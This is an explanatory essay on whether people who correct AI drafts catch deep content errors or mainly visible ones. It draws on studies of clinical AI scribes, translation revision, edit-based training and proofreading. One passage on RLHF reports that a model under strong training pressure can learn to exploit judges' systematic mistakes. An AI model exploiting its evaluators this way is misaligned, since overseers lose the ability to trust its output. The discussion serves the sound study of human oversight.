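# Do human corrections of AI text catch deep errors or only visible ones?

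## What a correction records and which errors count as deep

People spend a good deal of time correcting AI output. A translator repairs a machine's draft, a doctor amends a visit note that software wrote from a recording, and a programmer changes a few lines of suggested code before accepting it. Companies and researchers use these corrections to measure how good the output was and to train the next model. Both uses assume that correctors find the errors that matter, not mainly the most visible ones.

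An example makes the vocabulary easier. A language model wrote the following note about an invented clinic visit and, on instruction, put five faults in it:

> Ms Ortega came for a review of her migraines, which have become less frequent since March. She recieved advice on sleep and fluids. Regarding the matter of the headaches, it is the case that they are of a nature that is mostly in the evening. She will continue propranolol, 80 mg twice a day. Because the attacks are more frequent than in March, we will see her again in six weeks.

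A reader can tell that "recieved" is misspelled from the word alone, and that the next sentence is clumsy from that sentence alone. The first and last sentences contradict each other, but neither looks odd by itself, so the reader has to keep the whole text in mind to notice. The note also gives the dose as 80 mg, when the doctor said 40 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so a reader can confirm the error only by checking the recording or the prescription. Finally, the note omits Ms Ortega's statement that she had fainted twice.

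A *surface error* is visible in the form of the text, such as a misspelling or a clumsy sentence. A *deep error* is an error in the content of a text, or in what a program does, that a reader cannot see from its form, such as a wrong dose. A self-contradiction is a borderline case because all the evidence is on the page, but it counts as deep because both sentences are well formed. An *omission* is something that should be in the text and is not. It also counts as deep, and it is harder to catch because no word on the page is wrong.

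To spot an error, a reader may also need stored knowledge or a run of the program, neither of which comes up in the Ortega note. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers mark faults in news paragraphs written by people and by the language models of the day. Their scheme has one label for facts the annotator knows to be wrong (a Japanese prime minister named Justin Trudeau) and another, "Needs Google", for claims that take a search to verify. Which label applies depends on what the annotator knows, since someone who had never heard of Trudeau would need the search. In code, a loop that stops one item short can look correct, and often nobody notices the fault until someone runs the program on an input that exposes it.

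Omissions are also a problem for researchers. Dou and colleagues told their workers to highlight the smallest span containing a problem, with a minimum of one word, but a missing fact has no span to highlight. None of their ten labels covers missing content. Translation scholars routinely put omission near the top of their lists of errors, as *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) does in its error scheme, probably because translators can compare the draft with the source text line by line.

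### Harm is a separate question

In ordinary speech, calling an error "deep" can refer both to how much harm it does and to how much a reader must consult to see it. Misspelled drug names show that an error can be harmful but easy to see. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, found "Zorfan" for Zofran and "simethacone" for simethicone in a database of nursing-home records. Anyone who knows the drugs sees these errors at once, but they can still leave staff unsure what to give, which may delay the patient's treatment. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who use an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Several described misspelled names of less common medicines, including chemotherapy agents, as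 clinically consequential.

An error of about the same size can leave no visible trace. Mercaptamine and mercaptopurine are both real drugs, one for a rare inherited disease and the other for leukaemia. *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* (2020) cites them as a pair that people confuse. If one appears where the doctor meant the other, a spellchecker won't flag it, because both names are spelled correctly.

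Professional translation assessors have long distinguished an error's type from its severity. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list for a widely used translation quality framework, treats error type, severity and root cause as separate attributes, with severity reflecting the effect on the text's usability. In *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, a scheme for legal translation in international institutions, Prieto Ramos (2023) sets penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 5 points. The penalty is 1 point for a wrong verb ending and 5 for turning $870,941 of interest into 870.94 million dollars, which can disqualify the translation. A reader needs the source to detect that error or a wrong year, but the penalty for a wrong year is only 2 points when it is the first of several references to the same date. Prieto Ramos adds that a punctuation error may be critical in one passage and insignificant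 in another.

Omissions show the same spread. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. They found omissions in 64 notes, more than any other kind of error. On a scale of potential harm that runs to 5, they gave 28 of those omissions a 1 and seven a 4 or 5. An omission is equally invisible on the page whether the draft left out a patient's use of supplements, an example of a 1, or a CT scan the clinician had discussed, an example of a 5.

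A "deep" error here is one that is hard to see from the form of the text, whether or not it is serious. A low detection rate for deep errors therefore doesn't by itself measure danger. The danger also depends on which of the missed errors would have hurt someone.

### What the record of a correction contains

Software usually recovers corrections by comparing the draft with the final version. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 200 clinical notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* They used a diff, an algorithm that lines up two texts and lists the words a person inserted, deleted or replaced, and found 1,804 edits. Each edit consists of a location, the old text (empty for an insertion) and the new text (empty for a deletion).

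A correction does not record the reason for the change. In the interviews, 25 of the 30 clinicians described edits they made for billing, legal or evidentiary purposes. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case that turned out to be wrong. In a diff, that edit looks just like the repair of a mistake. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set from the chip company NVIDIA, has the same gap. Paid editors revised AI responses in line with other people's feedback, but the researchers did not record which comments each editor acted on. They had to use a language model to infer this from the summaries that the editors wrote alongside their changes.

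A more serious gap in the record concerns the words that nobody changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) defines the record as a context *x* supplied by the user, a draft *y* produced by the model, and the user's edited version *y′*. The draft's penalty is the *edit distance* between *y* and *y′*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the user changes nothing, which the paper calls an empty edit, then *y′* = *y* and the penalty is zero.

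A draft may have no corrections because it was correct, because the reader missed its errors, or because nobody read it. The Davis physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited. Many of those may have been fine, since in the separate rating exercise the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they assessed, but the edit figures alone can't show which ones were not. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes as an early sign that physicians' vigilance is changing, which makes sense only if physicians sometimes leave notes unedited without examining them.

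The size of an edit also doesn't depend on how important the error is. Rewriting the clumsy sentence in the Ortega note as "Her headaches come mostly in the evening" takes 17 word-level edits, while correcting the dose takes only one.

### Detection rate and share of corrections

Two measures of what correctors find are easy to confuse. The *detection rate* for a kind of error is the fraction of errors of that kind in the text that the corrector found. The *share of corrections* for a kind of error is the fraction of all the corrections a person made that were of that kind.

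Suppose a text contains *n*ₛ surface errors and *n*_d deep ones, and a corrector finds a fraction *r*ₛ of the first and *r*_d of the second. If every correction repairs one error, the share of corrections that are deep is

*r*_d *n*_d / (*r*ₛ *n*ₛ + *r*_d *n*_d).

The share of corrections that are deep therefore depends on how many errors of each kind the draft contained. In a draft with 20 surface errors and 20 deep ones, a corrector who catches 90% of surface errors and 30% of deep ones makes 18 surface corrections and 6 deep ones, so a quarter of her corrections are deep. In a draft with 10 surface errors and 90 deep ones, she makes 9 surface corrections and 27 deep ones, so the deep share is three quarters. She still catches only 30% of the deep errors in the second draft and misses 63 of them.

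Modern language models rarely misspell anything, so their drafts give a corrector few surface errors to fix, and a large share of deep corrections is to be expected even from an inattentive one. For example, among 713 edited passages in the diff study by Guo and colleagues, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, while only 7.2% involved language style. These figures show at most that clinicians concentrate on substance, not that they catch the errors in it. The researchers did not check the drafts or the final notes for correctness, and they sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so nobody knows how many errors stayed in. Their categories also follow subject matter, not visibility, so a corrected drug name and a corrected dose both fall under medication.

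Only the detection rate shows whether correctors find deep errors, and calculating it requires knowing independently how many errors there were to find. The cleanest way to know this is to use *planted errors*, which experimenters put into a text on purpose. The count is then exact, but the planted errors may differ from natural ones. Lu and colleagues tested software, not people, on drug names they had misspelled by randomly inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing letters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of their detectors scored 0.947 on these names and 0.786 on unfamiliar names from real nursing-home records.

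The alternative is a careful second check by experts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, annotated 300 AI responses themselves for each type of error and compared the results with those of crowd workers, who reported too few factual errors, especially when the response had an assertive tone. The authors call their own annotations a useful estimate of the true error rates and not strictly an unbiased one. That caution is right, since experts miss things too, and any error that both groups overlook drops out of the denominator and makes the first group look better than it was. (Statistical methods can estimate such unseen errors from the overlap between two readers.)

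### Where the corrections come from

*Edit-based supervision* means training or scoring a model using people's edits to its output. Misra and colleagues have writing assistants and coding agents in mind, where users make edits during ordinary work, at no extra cost to the developer. A single edit can give the developer a text to imitate, a preference for the edited version over the draft, or a penalty to reduce.

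Coding tools already do this on a large scale. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual Copilot users, including outputs they had accepted or modified, unless they opted out. Business and enterprise customers were exempt. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describe turning users' responses into rewards for the company's coding model and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. They count it as one sign of success if the model's edit persists in the user's code. But an edit can persist because it is right or because nobody has looked at it closely, so this measure has the same weakness as the empty edit.

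Translation agencies and hospitals accumulate corrections through *post-editing*, which means correcting a machine's draft. The rest come from paid annotators. Wang and colleagues recruited over 7,000 annotators from more than 80 countries, some to write feedback and others to edit, and kept about 14,500 edited responses as demonstrations for training. Early on, many editors followed their own opinion instead of the feedback, and their edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average. The researchers suspect that deleting was less work than writing something new. If so, paid editors have an incentive to leave omissions unrepaired.

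Misra and colleagues expect better from ordinary users because a person who needs the result has a stake in getting it right. That is a fair argument about motive, but even a motivated user would need the prescription, or a clear memory of the visit, to know that the dose in the Ortega note was wrong.

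## Three answers to the question and where they part

Researchers disagree about how far to trust human corrections, and most lean towards one of three views. On the *surface view*, people mainly correct visible errors. On the *signal view*, corrections are among the best evidence of what is wrong with a text, especially when they come from someone who needs the result. On the *task view*, people can find both visible and deep errors, depending on what they are looking for, what they know and what they can check the text against. These labels are not the researchers' own, and some of their work supports more than one view.

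### The surface view: correctors fix what shows

In support of the surface view, Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for shortcuts, relying more on fluency and complex language than on factual accuracy, which takes more effort to check. They connect this with *language ideology*, the habit of judging people's intelligence and trustworthiness by their style and tone. They also suspect that annotators form an overall impression first and then mark errors to match it. If so, annotators credit a text that makes a good impression with accuracy they haven't checked.

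McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, apply a similar argument to training. They worked at OpenAI on *critic models*, which point out faults in a text or program for a human judge. Their argument concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. RLHF takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but they call it "fundamentally limited" by people's capacity to judge correctly. They thought typical people could no longer judge model output consistently without help, and that experts would soon reach their limit. An answer whose error no judge notices earns the same reward as a correct one. If the judges' mistakes follow a pattern, a model under strong enough training pressure can learn to exploit them.

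Even diligent reviewers can miss omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft shows that a controlling precedent is missing. It argues that the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research, so reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle". That is too strong as a general rule. Checking the note against the recording of Ms Ortega's visit would reveal that her fainting was missing, and a specialist may know the leading case by heart. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has neither such a record nor such knowledge.

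A draft can also influence how people repair it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studies novices who edit spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers. It borrows a worry from machine translation research that editors *anchor* on the draft, meaning that they accept or touch up flawed text when they should rewrite it.

Hosking and colleagues concede that precise instructions, plenty of examples and knowledgeable annotators could partly reduce the influence of first impressions. This is close to the task view, so the remaining disagreement is over how much these measures would help.

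### The signal view: corrections show what is wrong

Defenders of the signal view compare corrections with rankings, the usual alternative. In a ranking, an annotator marks the better of two responses to one prompt, producing a *preference pair*. In *RLHF-V*, a paper on models that describe images, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that rankings of long descriptions are ambiguous. If one description misreads a clock and the other gets something else wrong, annotators struggle to choose, and their choice still doesn't give the model the correct time.

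Yu and colleagues split the difference *Y* between a better and a worse response into three parts:

*Y* = *Y*ₚ + *Y*ₛ + *Y*ₙ.

Here *Y*ₚ is the behaviour people really prefer, such as accuracy. *Y*ₛ is a shallow bias, such as a word that happens to be more common in the winning responses, and *Y*ₙ is random variation in wording. Two separately written responses differ in all three, and training may reinforce the wrong one. If an annotator changes only the false segment, the two versions differ almost entirely in *Y*ₚ. Changing 80 mg to 40 mg in the Ortega note gives two texts that are identical except for the dose, so a model trained on them can't learn to prefer one for its style.

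This is a good argument that a deep correction is valuable once somebody has made it. But Yu and colleagues asked their annotators to correct false statements about an image they could look at. An editor who rewrites the clumsy sentence in the Ortega note but doesn't change the dose produces a pair of texts that differ only in style.

Ordinary users get no such instruction. Misra and colleagues rely on the users' stake in the result, and *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case earlier. Edits can also reveal wishes that users would never think to put in a prompt. Gao and colleagues say that users edit to suit their preferences "in addition to improving the correctness". But the preferences in their own test tasks are almost all about form and tone, such as bullet points for notes on a Wikipedia page or emojis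 in a tweet-style summary. In their framework, they even attribute every edit to a preference of this sort. A supporter of the surface view could therefore accept all of this as evidence that edits are an excellent guide to people's taste in formatting.

Misra and colleagues don't need users to catch every error. They allow that an edited text may still be far from the best one, in which case a model that imitates it may learn its remaining faults. Treating the edit as a preference requires only that the edited version be better than the draft.

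A more recent defence concerns what people write back to a chatbot, for instance to point out a mistake. Other researchers have called such feedback inherently noisy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the apparent noise to the way researchers score the feedback. Usually, one model revises a response with and without the feedback, and another judges which revision is better. They argue that the judging model often chooses general polish over a real repair, especially when the fault is one that models fail to find by themselves. For part of their evidence, however, a language model both planted the faults and wrote the "user feedback" about them. That evidence can show how useful a complaint is, but not how often people notice a fault.

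### The task view: it depends on what the corrector is doing

Programmers often overlook security flaws when they review each other's code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) examine the hypothesis that the cause is their "mental attitude". Reviewers may not see security as their responsibility, or may count on colleagues and tools to deal with it. On this account, many of them have the skill to find the flaws but see no reason to look. Braz and colleagues tested this by asking some reviewers to concentrate on security.

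Research on translation puts more weight on what the corrector can consult. Ipsen and Dam (2016), in *Translation Revision*, distinguish two ways of checking someone else's translation. In *monolingual* revision, the reviser reads the translation for language and logic, and checks the source text only if a passage looks doubtful. In *comparative* revision, she reads both texts, so she can check systematically for accuracy and completeness. A monolingual reviser may see no reason to check the source when a mistranslation is fluent or a sentence has been dropped.

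Handbook writers disagree about how serious this is. According to *La relecture unilingue* (Robert 2014), Paul Horguelin and Louise Brunette hold that only comparison with the source text can verify that a translation conveys the whole message exactly. Brian Mossop thinks that rereading the translation alone "can be very effective" and that people can become good at spotting probable mistranslations this way. Presumably many mistranslations leave a trace, such as a sentence that makes little sense in its context, but the wrong dose in the Ortega note does not.

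In Mossop's ideal procedure, the reviser checks for different errors in separate readings, starting with logic and style, then accuracy and completeness against the source, then grammar and punctuation, with a separate check of the numbers. Separate readings are worthwhile only if someone looking for one kind of error tends to overlook others. According to Robert, Mossop admits that he based his advice on logic because there was no empirical research.

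People may also decide that checking isn't worth the time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) study *overreliance*, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. They argue that people overrely strategically, weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, whereas others had attributed overreliance to bias or misplaced trust. They note that few people use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. They predict less overreliance when checking is easier or being right brings a larger reward.

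Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and finding an error that is there takes κ minutes on average. After *V* minutes of checking, the reader has found it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). An error costs *R* minutes to repair if she finds it and *c* minutes of someone's time later if she doesn't. To keep the total time as low as possible, she should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. That happens after

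*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

Errors then remain in a fraction *q*† of drafts. If *q* is already below *q*†, she shouldn't check at all.

In one example, a draft has a 10% chance of containing a wrong figure that takes five minutes to find and ten to repair. If a missed error wastes ten hours, then by the formula the reader checks for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the errors. If a missed error wastes only one hour, she doesn't check and catches none. A link to the source changes this second case without changing her ability. It cuts the time to find the error to half a minute, so she checks for just over a minute and catches 90%.

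Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters and that the reader knows how often drafts are wrong, which real readers rarely do. Still, the formula shows that errors that take longer to find can go uncaught more often even when readers have no bias towards surface errors. A user's stake in the result raises *c* but does not shorten κ.

### Four questions that could settle it

The three views predict different answers to four questions. Supporters of the signal view say little about detection rates, so some of their entries are inferred from their assumptions.

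| Question | Surface view | Signal view | Task view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people detect deep errors at a lower rate than surface errors? | Yes, in most settings | Not by much, if they need the result | It depends on their instructions, knowledge and sources |
| Does fluent AI text widen the gap? | Yes, because readers take fluency for accuracy | No, because they have less to polish and more time for content | Mainly for readers who have nothing to check against |
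| Is the cause attention, knowledge or missing sources? | Mostly attention, then knowledge as models improve | A user who needs the text usually lacks none of them | Any of them, depending on the error |
| Does training pass the gap on to the model? | Yes, and it may widen it | Only a little, because edits still improve on drafts | Yes, to the extent that working conditions let errors through |

Researchers could answer the question directly by planting deep and visible errors in a text and comparing how many of each readers catch. If readers caught far more of the visible ones, that would be a problem for Misra and colleagues, because their penalty would be higher for a clumsy but accurate draft than for a smooth one with a wrong dose. This result alone wouldn't decide between the surface view and the task view, since both predict it when people read without instructions or sources. Researchers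 would have to repeat the test with readers who have the source and know that they should check the content. If the difference remained large, that would favour the surface view.

To test whether fluent text hides deep errors, experimenters could put the same errors into a smooth, confident version and a hesitant one. In Lijo's model, a reader who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are lets ten times as many through, provided she still checks at all. Fluency could let errors through by encouraging that belief. Someone who compares every dose with the prescription should catch a wrong dose in either version. Spelling mistakes may put readers on their guard, so the experimenters would need to vary tone and surface errors separately.

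**Attention, knowledge or sources.** Researchers could warn some readers what to look for, recruit specialists, or provide the source, and see which raises the detection rate. McAleese and colleagues rank short reviews first among the reasons their contractors missed bugs in code, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some bugs. The causes can also combine. To catch a wrong dose, a reader may need both the prescription and a warning to check it, so testing each remedy only by itself could make all of them look useless.

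**Training.** The direct test would be to train one copy of a model on the human corrections and another on the same corrections after experts have repaired the remaining deep errors, then count the deep errors each copy makes. McAleese and colleagues describe a similar comparison as the ideal evaluation, between models trained with and without a critic helping the human judges. They found it too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They note that this might be wrong because critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent ones of their own.

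The signal view could hold even with a low detection rate if different users overlook different errors, because one user's corrections can make up for another's misses. In Misra and colleagues' formal model, every user has at least some chance of turning any draft into the best response. But collecting more edits won't help if nearly everyone overlooks the same kind of error.

Even a correct edit can teach a model the wrong thing. If a clinician adds a recent laboratory result that the model never received, a model trained on the edited note may learn to invent laboratory results. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) call clinicians' edits "in theory, ideal supervision", but they estimate that in a collection of 30,000 visits, more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support. Anyone running the training test would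 need to exclude such edits, because otherwise the corrections with the most medical content could produce the less truthful model.

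## What proofreaders miss

Long before language models wrote drafts, psychologists planted errors in texts and counted how many of them readers caught. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether people catch deep errors less often than surface errors.

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 to correct four passages on paper, two easy narratives and two harder texts on psychology. Each passage was about 350 words and contained 24 planted errors, eight each in spelling, grammar and meaning. Participants had seven minutes for each passage, long enough to read it several times. Levy had allowed a minute and a half in earlier proofreading experiments with the same mix of easy and difficult passages.

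The misspellings had extra, missing, swapped or wrong letters. The grammar errors included wrong verb endings, punctuation and capital letters. Shafto made meaning errors by replacing a word with one that fitted the grammar but not the sense, such as "moon" for "sun", or by swapping two words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". These errors count as deep because the altered sentences were still well formed, but they are among the easier deep errors to catch because the surrounding text often reveals them.

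| Kind of error | Example | Found and corrected | Corrected when marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "graeter danger" | 76% | 92% |
| Grammar | "it plaster itself on the mountain" | 63% | 82% |
| Meaning | snow that is "never building up", in a sentence about its weight moving ice downhill | 39% | 76% |

At these rates, a participant proofreading an ordinary passage left about two misspellings, three grammar errors and five meaning errors in it. Meaning errors made up a third of the errors Shafto planted and half of those left after proofreading.

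The last column of the table covers passages in which Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, so participants only had to correct them. Its figures are the scores without marking plus the improvement Shafto reports for each kind of error. Marking the errors narrowed the gap between spelling and meaning errors from 37 percentage points to 16, so more than half of the gap came from not noticing the errors. The rest came from correcting them, since participants failed to fix about a quarter of the meaning errors even when the wrong word was marked. According to Shafto, Hacker and co-authors found in 1994 that readers were better at both finding and correcting spelling errors than meaning errors.

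The instructions may explain part of the gap. According to Shafto, participants were told to mark and correct any word that contained an error, as they would in everyday proofreading. Those who thought of proofreading as looking for typos may not have checked for wrong meanings.

In Shafto's study, older participants did as well as younger ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, even though they had larger vocabularies. The age difference became clearer when Shafto adjusted for vocabulary. This suggests that the older readers missed more errors because they lacked attention, not knowledge of the language, but Shafto did not measure attention directly. Knowledge also mattered, because within each age group people with larger vocabularies caught more errors.

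### One word or several

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) divide reading into processes that help explain why misspellings are easier to catch than wrong words that are spelled correctly. A reader has to establish whether a string of letters is a word and exactly which letters it contains. She also retrieves the word's meaning and grammar, combines them with the rest of the sentence, and checks that the word belongs there. She can catch "trcak" for "track" as soon as she sees that it isn't a word. If runners are training on the "trial" behind the high school, she has to read the letters closely enough not to see "trail", and then notice that "trial" makes no sense there.

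Schotter and colleagues tested both kinds of error by having people read one sentence at a time and say after each whether it contained a spelling error. A third of the sentences did. Readers caught 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words, and wrongly flagged only 2 to 4% of the correct sentences. The eight-point gap between non-words and wrong words is much smaller than Shafto's, but the task was also much easier. Readers knew what kind of error to look for, had only one sentence to check at a time and saw the word "INCORRECT!" for three seconds after each wrong answer. The result supports the task view, at least for errors that a reader can see from one sentence.

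Schotter and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Levy and co-authors and by Daneman and Stainton, in which people reading longer passages also caught fewer slips that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", than slips that produce a non-word. Readers are less likely to notice a wrong word that sounds right, such as "mail" for "male", than one that doesn't, such as "mile" for "male", perhaps because a reader who sounds out the sentence in her head hears the word she expects. Writing "form" for "from" breaks the grammar of most sentences, but writing "mercaptamine" for "mercaptopurine" leaves the grammar intact, so the reader has to know what the patient is being treated for to catch the error.

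Many meaning errors, like the contradiction about the migraines in the Ortega note, involve more than one sentence. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein made such errors easier to catch by putting the contradictory sentences next to each other and telling readers to search for contradictions. Some readers still missed them and rated their understanding as high. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text. A corrector's confidence that she has understood a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is consistent.

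Shafto cites earlier experiments in which background noise made readers worse at finding errors that depend on context, but not at finding misspellings. One would expect this difference if recognising a familiar word is close to automatic and combining several words is not. It also suggests that a tired or interrupted corrector would keep fixing typos while missing more errors in content.

Readers look less closely at words they expect to see. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave University of Pittsburgh students a 14-page biography of Al Gore, adapted from Wikipedia, with 40 misspellings. Some students saw "systim" after "solar", where most people can guess the word "system", and 86.67% caught the error. Others saw it after "cosmos", where the word is hard to guess, and 90.91% caught it. Across all the words,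 students caught about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% in unpredictable ones. The effect also appeared in two further experiments, although some of their statistical tests were inconclusive.

This may matter for AI drafts, because language models learn to write by predicting likely words and so tend to produce predictable text. But Harris and Perfetti tested misspellings, so we can only guess that readers also check facts less closely in predictable sentences.

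Their text also contained ten omitted words and ten repeated ones. The students knew to look for these as well as misspellings, but they found only 52% of the omissions and 48% of the repetitions, compared with 83% of the misspellings. In a separate experiment, the researchers presented the task as a comprehension test and invited students to circle any errors they noticed. Those students found 34% of the omissions, 31% of the repetitions and 71% of the misspellings. An omitted word usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "reporters gathered the White House lawn". The Ortega note omits the patient's fainting but its sentences remain grammatical, so proofreaders would probably find fewer than half of such omissions.

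*Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* (Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen, 2023) reports a Danish experiment in which 211 high-school students were asked to skim two texts and underline any language errors without going back. They underlined 71% of the word-order errors, 59% of the wrong verb forms, 55% of the grammatical gender mismatches and only 33% of the misspellings. On Shafto's account, the word-order errors should have been harder to find than the misspellings, because a reader has to take in several words to see that their order is wrong.

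Søby and colleagues warn against comparing the categories directly, since the errors also differed in other ways, such as their position in the text. The misspellings were also ones Danes often make, such as "siste" for "sidste" (last), which sounds the same. The researchers counted 1,099 misspellings in 71 school essays but only ten cases of the word-order error, which is typical of people learning Danish as a second language. Readers probably notice errors they are not used to seeing. So the number of words a reader must combine is only part of the explanation, and most readers who are skimming can miss an error that is visible on the page.

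### Knowing the fact and missing the error

So far the reader has had to notice that a text clashes with its own wording or context. Factual errors clash with something she knows, and people often miss those too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man with the ark was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) has two more questions of the same sort, about the museum that houses Michelangelo's *Mona Lisa* and about Macbeth's speech "To be or not to be". (Leonardo painted the picture, and the speech is Hamlet's.)

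Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their results. In the first study, participants knew that some questions might be faulty and knew the relevant facts, but across four faulty questions they still answered as if nothing was wrong 52.3% of the time. In the second study, participants judged statements true or false, with the wrong name at the start, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and the error rate fell to 26.5%. When the researchers later tried other names in place of Noah, hardly anyone accepted Nixon.

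Politeness could explain some of this, if people notice the slip but answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested that idea by offering "can't say" as an answer to every question. Their 98 German students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions, and 200 online workers in a second experiment did so for 54%. The researchers then asked those workers for the underlying facts directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. When they counted only the questions where a worker knew the fact, the rate was still 52%, so ignorance explained very little of the illusion.

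A common explanation is that people match only part of a sentence to what they remember. Moses is a biblical patriarch in a story about water and God's commands, which is close enough for the answer "two" to come to mind, but Nixon matches nothing. On this account, near misses are the errors most likely to get through. The wrong dose in the Ortega note is a near miss, but a reader would be more likely to stop at 80 grams.

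In one version of the experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid students 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one, so students could earn up to €12 on top of their fee. These students gave an average of 8.05 "Moses" answers to the 20 faulty questions, 16% fewer than the 9.58 given by students who were paid only the fee. Their number of correct answers did not rise reliably. This weakens the argument that users will catch errors because they have a stake in the result, although a few euros matter much less than a patient's health.

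Looking for factual errors in a story is closer to proofreading than answering the trivia question, which draws attention to the number of animals and away from the name. The psychologist Lisa Fazio describes several experiments in which people do this in The Conversation. In one story, a character who works at a planetarium says that Saturn is the largest planet. When participants read such stories one sentence at a time and decided whether each sentence contained an error, they caught about 30% of the errors. Fazio estimates that they knew enough to catch at least 70%, so they missed more than half of the errors they had the knowledge to find.

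Some research on the Moses illusion also bears on whether smooth text hides errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a study by Song and Schwarz in which fewer people fell for the illusion when the question was harder to process. This fits the surface view, but it is only indirect evidence about AI drafts, because a question can be hard to read without being written in a clumsy or hesitant style.

### Highlighted phrases and spelling checkers

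If readers miss errors mainly because they don't notice them, showing them where to look should help. It did in Shafto's experiment, but there the bold italics always meant that a word was wrong. When software marks passages for checking, a mark usually doesn't guarantee an error.

Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, tested a weaker form of help by printing some phrases in red in stories that contained both true and false statements about the world. Readers no longer had to find the factual claims, only to judge whether the red ones were correct. On a later general knowledge test, they were more likely to answer with an error from the story if it had been in red, even when it contradicted a well-known fact. Eslick and colleagues conclude that readers failed to evaluate the statements, rather than failing to find the ones that needed evaluating.

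The test measured what people repeated later, not what they noticed while reading, so it can't show that red type lowered the detection rate. It does show that extra attention to a phrase can make it more memorable without making the reader compare it with what she knows. General warnings didn't help either in *Learning errors from fiction*, a set of experiments from 2006. Students who knew that the stories contained errors relied on the stories just as much. Simpler stories, which should have left more attention for checking, didn't reduce this reliance.

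Missing an error can even weaken the knowledge a reader needs to catch it next time. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, participants answered general knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Afterwards, some gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had earlier answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. The same could happen to people who correct AI drafts all day, but the experiments didn't follow anyone through months of such work.

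A different problem is what happens to errors that a spelling checker leaves unmarked. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 65 students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and some with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged as errors.

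With the checker on, students left fewer of the flagged errors in the letter, but they also spoiled more correct passages by following bad advice. With the checker off, students with high verbal test scores did much better than those with low scores on the errors that the checker missed. With it on, the high scorers left nearly twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the low scorers. Galletta told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the software had become so sophisticated that some people trusted it too much.

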